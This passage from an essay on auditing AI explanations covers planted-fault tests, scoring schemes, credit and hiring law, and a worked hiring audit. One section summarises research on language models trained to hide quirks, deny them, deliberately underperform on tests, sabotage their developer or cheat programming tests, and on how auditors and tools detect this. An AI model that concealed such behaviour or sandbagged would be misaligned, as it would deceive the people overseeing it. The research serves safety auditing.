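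Recruiters decided when to look at the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so these figures don't show that the model made anyone fairer. That matters much less to an auditor of the process, who needs to know the ratio before asking what caused it, than to a company deciding whether to keep the model. The average is a bigger concern because it obscures differences between job categories. Women were over-represented among the contacted candidates in only 13 of 87 categories.

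The verdicts can also differ when the model is fair but its users' decisions are not. In the experiment with Italian and German professionals, the fair model ignored nationality, but the people who used it went on discriminating by nationality, which an audit of the model would have missed.

Stumpf and colleagues don't measure the recruiter's decisions in their own hiring example, although the hiring manager is one of the people they want to consult. Team performance can still cover these decisions, because they define it as the team's score on whatever metric one would use for the model alone. If that metric is the ratio between women's and men's selection rates, the team's performance is its fairness, and the team can't perform well while breaking a criterion that sets a minimum for the ratio. So the premise that a team can perform well and still breach a criterion is true of accuracy,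 as in the invented hiring screen, but not of performance in general.

Sometimes an audit's criterion is how accurate people are with the system's help. Suppose a company sells a diagnostic model to hospitals on the claim that it makes doctors more accurate. To check that claim, an auditor has to measure doctors with and without the model. The premise that audits never assess whether someone decides well with a system's help is false here. The auditor should also measure the model alone, because the claim can be true even if the model is more accurate than the doctors who use it. In the experiment on hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone would have reached 73%.

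### Explanations that nobody can use

Another objection applies even if the audit concerns only the model. Software can measure fidelity, stability and coverage without anyone reading an explanation, so a company that optimised for these scores might produce explanations that are true and thorough but that no auditor could understand.

The experiment with fraud analysts provides an example. One version of Shapley values, which compares a case only with others whose model output falls in a chosen range, was the most concise of the eight. It also had the best score for insertion AUC, one of the fidelity measures. But participants were about a third less likely, in terms of odds, to call it clear. (It was also the version that changed most after small changes to a case, so an auditor who checked stability would have had another reason to be suspicious.)

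This is a good reason to test explanations on people, but not much of a reason to use team accuracy as the test. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the confusing and clear versions, so in this experiment it would have missed the problem it was supposed to catch. Actual understanding, which is already on the Dagstuhl list, is a more direct test, because an auditor who can't follow the explanations will struggle to answer questions about the model. Researchers can also measure whether the explanations help auditors find faults, which is the consequence that matters most for an auditor.

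The objection is stronger when the explanations are for someone other than the auditor. If a bank gives its loan officers explanations so that they can catch the model's mistakes, it doesn't matter whether an auditor can understand them. The loan officers have to understand them under ordinary working conditions, and testing their decisions is the best way to find out whether they do. The participants in the test should be the bank's own officers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices, and the 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

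### Where the exclusion holds

The exclusion is right for the audits that Stumpf and colleagues seem to have had in mind, in which someone uses explanations to find out whether a model has a certain property. If a lender's model uses race, it does so however well the loan officers perform and whether or not they follow it. Team results would only add noise to the answer. In other audits, one or both measures belong at the centre:

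| What the audit asks | Team performance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a protected attribute? | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Do the final decisions treat groups alike? | Central, if scored by group outcomes | Helps to locate the cause |
| Can overseers catch the model's errors? | Relevant where the model is wrong | Central |
| Does the model make its users more accurate? | Central | Helps to explain the result |

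These questions are easy to confuse because "system" can mean a model alone or a model together with the people around it. An auditor should settle which one the criterion covers before choosing measures. A company will prefer an audit of the model if the model looks better than the company's decisions, and an audit of the process if its recruiters correct a biased model. Either choice can be legitimate, but no one should assume from a certificate for the model that the decisions are fair, and a certificate for the process may lapse when the recruiters change.

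## Testing auditors on faults planted in a model

A direct way to judge an explanation meant for auditors is to test whether auditors who have it reach correct verdicts more often than auditors who don't. Such a test measures performance on the audit itself, whereas team performance concerns the work the system was built for. Because nobody knows the right verdict for most real models, researchers plant a fault in a model so that they know what an auditor ought to find.

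### How to set up the test

Suppose someone wants to know whether Shapley values help auditors catch a lender that penalises people for where they live. Using the four-factor lending model, the test could go like this:

1. Plant the fault by adding 1.5 points to the score of everyone in one postcode.
2. Confirm that the fault matters. The extra points reverse one of the sixteen decisions. Applicants whose only problem is a short history with high utilisation now score 0.5 instead of −1, so the lender refuses them.
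3. Add sound models as controls. These have the postcode in their data but ignore it.
4. Assign auditors at random. Some get decisions and explanations, others get only decisions, and nobody learns how many of the models are faulty.
5. Ask each auditor for a verdict and for the fault. Someone who rejects the faulty model because they dislike its delinquency penalty is right by accident.
6. Record the time taken and two rates:

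detection rate = faulty models flagged / all faulty models

false-alarm rate = sound models flagged / all sound models

### Why false alarms matter

An auditor who flags every model detects every fault, so the detection rate means little alone. Suppose auditors in each group examine 50 faulty and 50 sound models:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 25 (50%) | 40 (80%) |
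| Sound models flagged | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |
| Correct verdicts | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The explanations seem to help a lot if we look only at the first row. But the auditors make just as many mistakes as before, and have mostly become readier to flag things. Psychologists separate this readiness from real ability with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

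Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. The auditors' d′ falls from 1.28 without explanations to 1.09 with them, so they have become slightly worse at telling the models apart.

False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, explanations increase the number of faulty models auditors catch from 50 to 80, but also increase the number of sound models they flag from 90 to 360. That is nine extra false alarms for each extra detection. This may be acceptable if the fault is dangerous and a second check is cheap, but not if every flag takes a product off the market.

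Pressing a language model to confess can have a similar effect. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned 14 models that had learned to hide a quirk. The models confessed in about 4% of answers under a generic prompt and 22% under one that pressed them directly. But the direct prompt also produced false confessions to two of the 14 quirks from an unaltered model, which seemed to admit to seeking emotional bonds with users in 9% of its answers and to promoting itself in 6.5%. When pressed to name a goal, this model often invented one, such as keeping users engaged.

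### Shortcuts planted in image classifiers

In an early image experiment of this kind, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. The classifier could then correctly label 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. Heatmaps generally revealed this reliance. On the more lenient of two comparisons, their similarity to the expected map was between 0.78 and 0.98 out of 1.

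The people who saw heatmaps were less decisive. Fifty-four participants played quality testers at a company that sold dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one with a planted shortcut. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. Everyone saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how much they helped.

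A larger experiment added a control group. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 people rated models, about half of them with experience of training one. Some participants knew that the model might rely on a planted cue and others didn't. The paper counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class. These are the median ratings:

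| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who hadn't been warned. I think that is slightly harsh, since heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by a point, while the control group saw no difference. Still, a rating of 3 is noncommittal, and an auditor has to decide. Only warned participants with concept scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects what is wrong.

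The heatmaps also caused false alarms. When an image contained a planted hospital tag, heatmaps tended to highlight it even if the model ignored it. Average similarities between heatmaps from sound and faulty models ranged from 0.45 to 0.73, on a scale where two random images score close to 0. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore has to remove it and run the model again to check whether the model uses it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal even cues that nobody suspected.

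### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare tools. The exercise also included no fault-free model, so it could not measure how often teams report a fault that isn't there.

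Human teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same problem to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A tool for searching the training data and interpretability tools, which try to explain a model's internal activity, were key to success. These results call for caution because Anthropic developed the agent on the same model it used for the test.

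Two later exercises included sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. To win, the team had to be at least 90% sure that each faulty model was underperforming deliberately, be no more than 50% sure of this for each sound model, and support every accusation with readable evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic looked for models trained to sabotage the company, with help from an AI agent that produced about 2,100 test conversations.

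| Exercise | Faulty models caught | Sound models flagged | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperformance, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 160 person-hours |
| Sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 hours |

The first team would have done better by flagging all five models. The models without planted faults had harmless oddities that made them look suspicious, both in their answers and in probes of their internal activity. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

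The second result is much better, but the saboteurs hadn't been taught to hide. The AI agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three. The agent had flagged individual conversations with the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, and the researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

### Which tools helped

AuditBench, the benchmark from Sheshadri and colleagues, lets researchers compare auditing tools on many models. It has 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The team trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making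 ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

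The three best tools use a second AI to write prompts that question the model in unusual ways, and they don't produce explanations. Without the second AI, the same techniques did no better than chatting with the model.

Interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. They could still help a lot in particular cases. The auditor identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, although it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the questioning tools.

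Explanations therefore added something to plain questioning in some cases, but better questioning usually added more. This ranking isn't final, because a tool's score depends on how well someone built it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty tool and reports success rates of 83% to 91% on the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The new rates are about the same as those of the best questioning tool on those models. Steering is also closer to questioning than to explanation, since it changes the model's internal activity to get a more honest answer.

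*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small add-on to train models to describe their own learned behaviour. An auditor with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, which the paper calls the best result so far. The paper reports 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench's own figure is 58.0%, which would make the lead negligible.

These success rates don't count false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, so an auditor that suspects everything can do well. Shenoy and colleagues give a false-alarm figure for a different test. Their add-on produced claims of some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that had it, and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. A single claim is therefore weak evidence, because it is only about twice as likely to come from a model that deliberately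 underperforms as from one that doesn't.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

A planted fault can be unrealistically easy to find. Training a model intensively on one odd behaviour leaves traces in its internal activity even when the conversation is about something else, so an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation. *Would this change your answer?* argues that natural faults often lack such traces. In one example, a model misreads code because two parameters are called "max" and "min". Those words are already in the prompt, so an auditor learns little from finding them in the model's internal activity.

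The paper tested three interpretability tools that had worked on planted faults. An AI predictor had to say whether changing the prompt would alter a naturally occurring behaviour, and none of the tools helped it do better than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. This is the best evidence I know of that success on planted faults may not carry over to naturally occurring behaviour. It isn't conclusive, because predicting the effect of a change is a different task from discovering an unknown fault.

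The way a fault is planted also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Interpretability tools still found some versions far more easily than others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise.

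Some planted faults may also rarely show in a model's responses, and an auditor shouldn't lose points for missing those. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. It required the behaviour to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an unaltered model. Only seven of the 13 passed. The models tested were versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, so the main AuditBench results may not have this problem.

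Results from one planted fault, even a realistic one, support conclusions only about similar faults. Auditors who always catch a penalty based on postcode might miss one that applies only to women over 50. It is better to plant several kinds of fault, in several ways, and report the results separately.

### Finding out why an explanation failed

Planting faults in a model is still the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether an explanation helps auditors find problems. An explanation can score well on fidelity without helping them, and only a test like this would reveal that. The test doesn't show why auditors missed a fault, but the other measures can.

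Take the lending model with the postcode penalty, and an applicant from that postcode with a short history and high utilisation. Compared with someone who has no adverse factors and lives elsewhere, the Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilisation and 1.5 for the postcode. If auditors with explanations miss the fault, there are several possible reasons:

- The software gave the postcode a value of 0, which is a failure of fidelity.
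- The auditors saw only the top two reasons, so the explanation was true but incomplete.
- Nobody in their sample lived in that postcode, which is a failure of coverage.
- They saw the 1.5 but thought it too small to matter, although it reversed the decision. This is a failure of understanding.

Each problem needs a different remedy, and better software would fix only the first. The AuditBench results include a case like the last problem. Sparse autoencoders found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor asked the model generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

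Fidelity tests also take little effort, so researchers can run them first. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a misleading cue in a model and used fidelity tests to pick the explanation method most likely to expose it. The debugging experiment supported the choice. Researchers can therefore use fidelity tests to discard weak methods before involving auditors, but they still need auditors to find out whether the remaining methods are useful.

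## From separate measures to an audit verdict

One way to combine the measures is to apply them in sequence, testing fidelity first and recruiting auditors afterwards. An explanation must pass each test before it reaches the next. The alternative is a weighted sum, in which each measure is weighted by its importance and an explanation passes if its total score is high enough.

Liao and colleagues propose a weighted sum of the separate measures. They surveyed people about which qualities of an explanation matter for which use, and suggest basing the weights on the answers. A method with a low total for auditing would then come with a warning against using it in audits. A sum lets a method's strengths make up for its weaknesses, which is appealing because no method is best at everything, but is also a problem in an audit.

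### A false letter with a good score

Suppose a lender sends every refused applicant the same letter, giving the length of time they have lived at their address as the reason. The four-factor lending model doesn't use that information, so the letter is always false. But it never varies, every refused applicant gets one, and anyone can understand it. The lender could instead send Shapley values, which would be true but less stable, unavailable for some applicants and hard to read.

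The table compares the two using made-up scores. The weights are the survey's importance ratings for auditing, with the completeness rating used as the weight for coverage.

| | Weight | False letter | True Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.66 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 4.28 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Stability | 3.97 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | **72%** | **69%** |

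With a pass mark of 70%, the false letter passes and the true explanation fails. Adding more measures makes this worse. If all twelve qualities in the survey count, fidelity gets only 10.6% of the weight, so an explanation with no fidelity could score 89%.

Giving fidelity more weight helps less than one might expect. If fidelity has a share w of the total weight and the explanation is perfect in every other respect, then:

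lowest fidelity that can pass = 1 − (1 − pass mark) / w

In a weighted sum with half of the weight on fidelity and a pass mark of 70%, an explanation with a fidelity of 0.4 can still pass if it gets full marks on the other measures. Even if fidelity gets all the weight, an explanation only needs a fidelity equal to the pass mark.

Applying the measures in sequence, with a minimum for fidelity, prevents high scores on other measures from making up for low fidelity. But the verdict then depends heavily on one threshold and one fidelity measure, so the auditor has to justify both in advance. A strict minimum may also rule out every explanation, and the auditor then has to rely on other evidence.

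Coverage below the minimum should narrow the verdict, while fidelity below the minimum should disqualify the explanation. An explanation method that covers only 60% of cases can still be good evidence about those cases, as long as the auditor makes no claims about the rest. But if only 60% of the explanations are true and the auditor can't tell which, none of them is safe to use. A weighted sum is still a reasonable way to choose among explanations that meet every minimum.

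### What 67 people thought an audit needs

The survey by Liao and colleagues had two groups of participants. The first was 35 experts on explainable AI, each of whom considered one of five applications, including hiring and loans. The second was 32 people recruited online who had experience of investing. They considered only an investment adviser, after a short training exercise on what the twelve qualities meant. Both groups rated how important each quality was for several uses of explanations, from 1 to 5. These are the seven highest combined ratings for auditing a model:

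| Quality | Rating | On the Dagstuhl list for audits? |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.66 | Yes |
| Openness about the explanation's limits | 4.36 | No |
| Completeness | 4.28 | Yes, as coverage |
| Communicating the model's uncertainty | 4.06 | No |
| Stability | 3.97 | Yes |
| Interactivity (answering follow-up questions) | 3.93 | No |
| Comprehensibility | 3.60 | Partly, as actual understanding |

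Fidelity was rated highest, which is consistent with a sequence that starts with it. Most of its lead came from the investors, who rated it half a point above openness about limits. The experts rated it only 0.11 points higher.

The most important quality missing from the Dagstuhl list is openness about limits, which means that an explanation includes the conditions under which it holds. Rules include these conditions, but a list of attributions usually doesn't. Stumpf and colleagues include knowing an explanation's limits among their criteria for improving models, so they may have left it off their audit list by mistake.

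An auditor's understanding may still be important despite the low rating for comprehensibility. Participants rated how easy an explanation should be to understand, and an auditor with enough time can understand a difficult one.

The twelve options did not include trust, reliance or team performance. Liao and colleagues asked only about qualities of explanations, not about the results of using them. The survey therefore can't support or undermine the two most debatable choices in the Dagstuhl list: including self-reported trust, and excluding performance and reliance.

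These are also opinions about imagined audits. Nobody in the survey had to reach a verdict using an explanation that was stable but incomplete, or complete but unstable. Liao and colleagues warn that their sample was small and that people's opinions may not match their behaviour.

The ratings are also too close together to work well as weights. Liao and colleagues expect explanations based on similar examples to score well for supporting decisions and badly for auditing, because such explanations are easy to understand and convey uncertainty but are not very stable or complete. With the ratings as weights, even an extreme version that scores 1 on both strengths, 0 on both weaknesses and 0.5 on everything else gets 51% for decision support and 49% for auditing. Someone would have to spread the weights further apart to produce a useful difference, and the survey gives no guidance on how far.

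### What the law asks of explanations

Legal duties can settle some of these questions, at least for particular decisions. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of its lending regulation, requires refusal notices to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bureau also forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. An auditor can check the first requirement with fidelity tests and the second with completeness tests.

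The second requirement is a problem for Ana's two-reason notice, which leaves out her short history and high utilisation. The lender could reply that neither was a principal reason on its own, but listing all four factors would be safer. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons and says only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lawful notice can still leave an applicant with little understanding. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB also accepts more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

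According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms on 12 May 2025. The circular had made clear that lenders who use such algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as any other lender. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, notes that the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day because its policy was no longer to issue guidance, and did not question their conclusions. Lenders still have this duty because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

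In April 2026, the bureau published a rule removing the "effects test" from its lending regulation, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the bureau now holds that the federal law on equal credit doesn't cover disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule kept the notices and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An audit under this regulation therefore depends less on comparing groups' approval rates and more on finding out what the model used, which makes the fidelity of explanations more important.

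In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated credit scoring in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that EU data protection law entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, the company must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

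An auditor who checks compliance with this ruling needs to test fidelity, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did. The auditor also needs to test whether customers understand the explanation, regardless of whether the auditor does.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. Someone harmed by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system rather than its developer, and applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

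It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendments didn't change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it formally applies. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Under the same amendments, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. On a plain reading, a rejected job applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 today.

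These duties all concern a decision about one person, so they have little to do with how far an explanation extends to other people. But availability matters a great deal, since a lender can't leave one refused applicant in five without reasons just because its software explained their cases badly. None of these laws requires anyone to trust the system.

### An audit of a hiring screen

Stumpf and colleagues sketch an evaluation of a hiring screen that sorts applicants into "pass" and "fail". They would show people several interfaces online and ask in a questionnaire how well the screen does its job, with members of the public playing applicants. This could reveal which interface makes the screen seem fairest, but an auditor has to find out whether the screen is fair. The following audit uses the same kind of screen and most of the same criteria, with different tests and made-up results.

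Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied to a company last year, and the screen passed 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The company says the screen ignores sex. An outside auditor has the applications and decisions, and can submit altered applications to the screen.

The auditor begins by turning the company's statement into a claim that a test could refute: changing only an applicant's first name, title and pronouns to those of the other sex should change the decision in fewer than 1% of cases. The auditor will test this on 1,000 random applications. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of four or fewer changed decisions would be only about 3%, so that result would support the claim. Sixteen or more would count against it, and anything in between would require a larger sample.

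A screen could also penalize career breaks for women but not men, and the random sample may include too few people with breaks to reveal this. The auditor therefore adds 300 applicants who have had a career break.

The auditor can run these tests without explanations, but needs them to find out why fewer women pass. Stumpf and colleagues suggest feature attributions for watchdogs, and the auditor uses them to decide where to look. The auditor then uses rules as evidence, which are easier to test. The auditor runs the explanation software, so the company can't choose the results.

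The auditor writes down every threshold before starting. Otherwise it would be too easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was close enough.

| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change sex only, random applicants | At most 4 of 1,000 decisions change | 2 change |
| Change sex only, applicants with career breaks | None of 300 decisions changes | None changes |
| Fidelity of each rule, on applications not used to find it | Right for at least 388 of 400 | 5 of 6 rules pass |
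| Stability of each rule | Same conditions in 10 runs out of 10 | All 5 pass |
| Coverage of rejections by those rules | At least 80% for each sex | Men 87%, **women 71%** |

(A rule that was right only 95% of the time would reach 388 in fewer than one test in twenty.)

The rule that failed was right for 324 of its 400 applications, or 81%. It was also the shortest and easiest to read, so it might have passed if the measures had been combined into a weighted sum.

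Because coverage is low for women, the auditor next examines the rejections that the rules don't explain, which involve 2,204 women and 910 men. In a sample of these women's applications, the attributions often give a large value to career breaks. The auditor therefore tests a new rule that the screen rejects people who have had a career break of more than a year and have less than five years' experience. The rule passes the fidelity and stability tests and raises coverage to 86% for women and 89% for men.

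The rule doesn't include sex, but 15% of the women and 3% of the men meet its conditions. The auditor removes the career break from the applications of those the screen rejected in this group and resubmits them. Another 650 women and 130 men now pass. This raises the pass rates to 30.5% for women and 31.3% for men, and reduces the difference from 6 percentage points to less than 1. The company's claim that the screen ignores sex was tested and not refuted, but the screen still puts women at a disadvantage.

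Equal pass rates wouldn't have settled the matter either. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warn that a model can treat groups equally in its decisions but use different reasoning for each. They want explanations to be the same for people who differ only in a protected attribute, and argue that explanations produced after the fact can never certify this. Their argument is strongest when an auditor can only observe decisions. Here the auditor can also change an applicant's sex and compare the explanations before and after. This test could expose different reasoning, but it could miss signs of sex that the auditor didn't think to change, such as membership of a women's football team.

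Before writing the report, the auditor takes a test too. A colleague selects 100 new applications, half of which the screen passed, and the auditor predicts the decisions. The auditor needs 90 correct predictions and gets 93. The auditor then predicts whether each of 50 specific changes would alter a decision, needs 40 correct, and gets 44.

The colleague also sets up six copies of the screen, then intercepts and changes the answers from some of them so that those copies reject more women. The auditor has to identify the faulty copies without knowing how many are faulty. The auditor classifies all six correctly, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening by guessing.

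The report gives the findings separately:

- Changing an applicant's sex alone alters fewer than 1% of decisions.
- Rejecting people with long career breaks and little experience accounts for most of the difference between men's and women's pass rates.
- The rules don't explain 14% of the rejections of women and 11% of the rejections of men.
- The findings apply to the version of the screen that the auditor tested, and the company must repeat the tests if it retrains the model.

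It also includes the thresholds, the rule that failed, the auditor's test results and how sure the auditor is of each finding. A single overall grade would hide the tension between the first two findings. Whether the treatment of career breaks is unlawful depends on the country's law and on whether the company can justify it, so the auditor leaves that question to a regulator or a court.

### What the hiring audit can't settle

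The audit shows that the screen penalises career breaks but not how it came to do so. The model may have learned this from recruiters' past decisions, or the company may have bought data from another employer with different jobs. To find out, the auditor would need records of where the training data came from and who labelled it.

The auditor also can't say whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the job. The company rejected 98% of the applicants who met the rule's conditions, so it has almost no evidence either way if it tries to defend the rule by arguing that people with long breaks perform worse. A perfectly faithful explanation of the screen wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the applicants. The company could collect some by interviewing a random sample of the people the screen rejects, but it would have to hire some of them to learn how well they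 work.

The audit also leaves open whether the company properly informed its applicants, a question of what Stumpf and colleagues call informational fairness. Applicants may not know that software rejected them or that a career break counted against them, which would make it hard for them to complain. To assess informational fairness, the auditor would have to read the company's letters and ask applicants what they understood from them.
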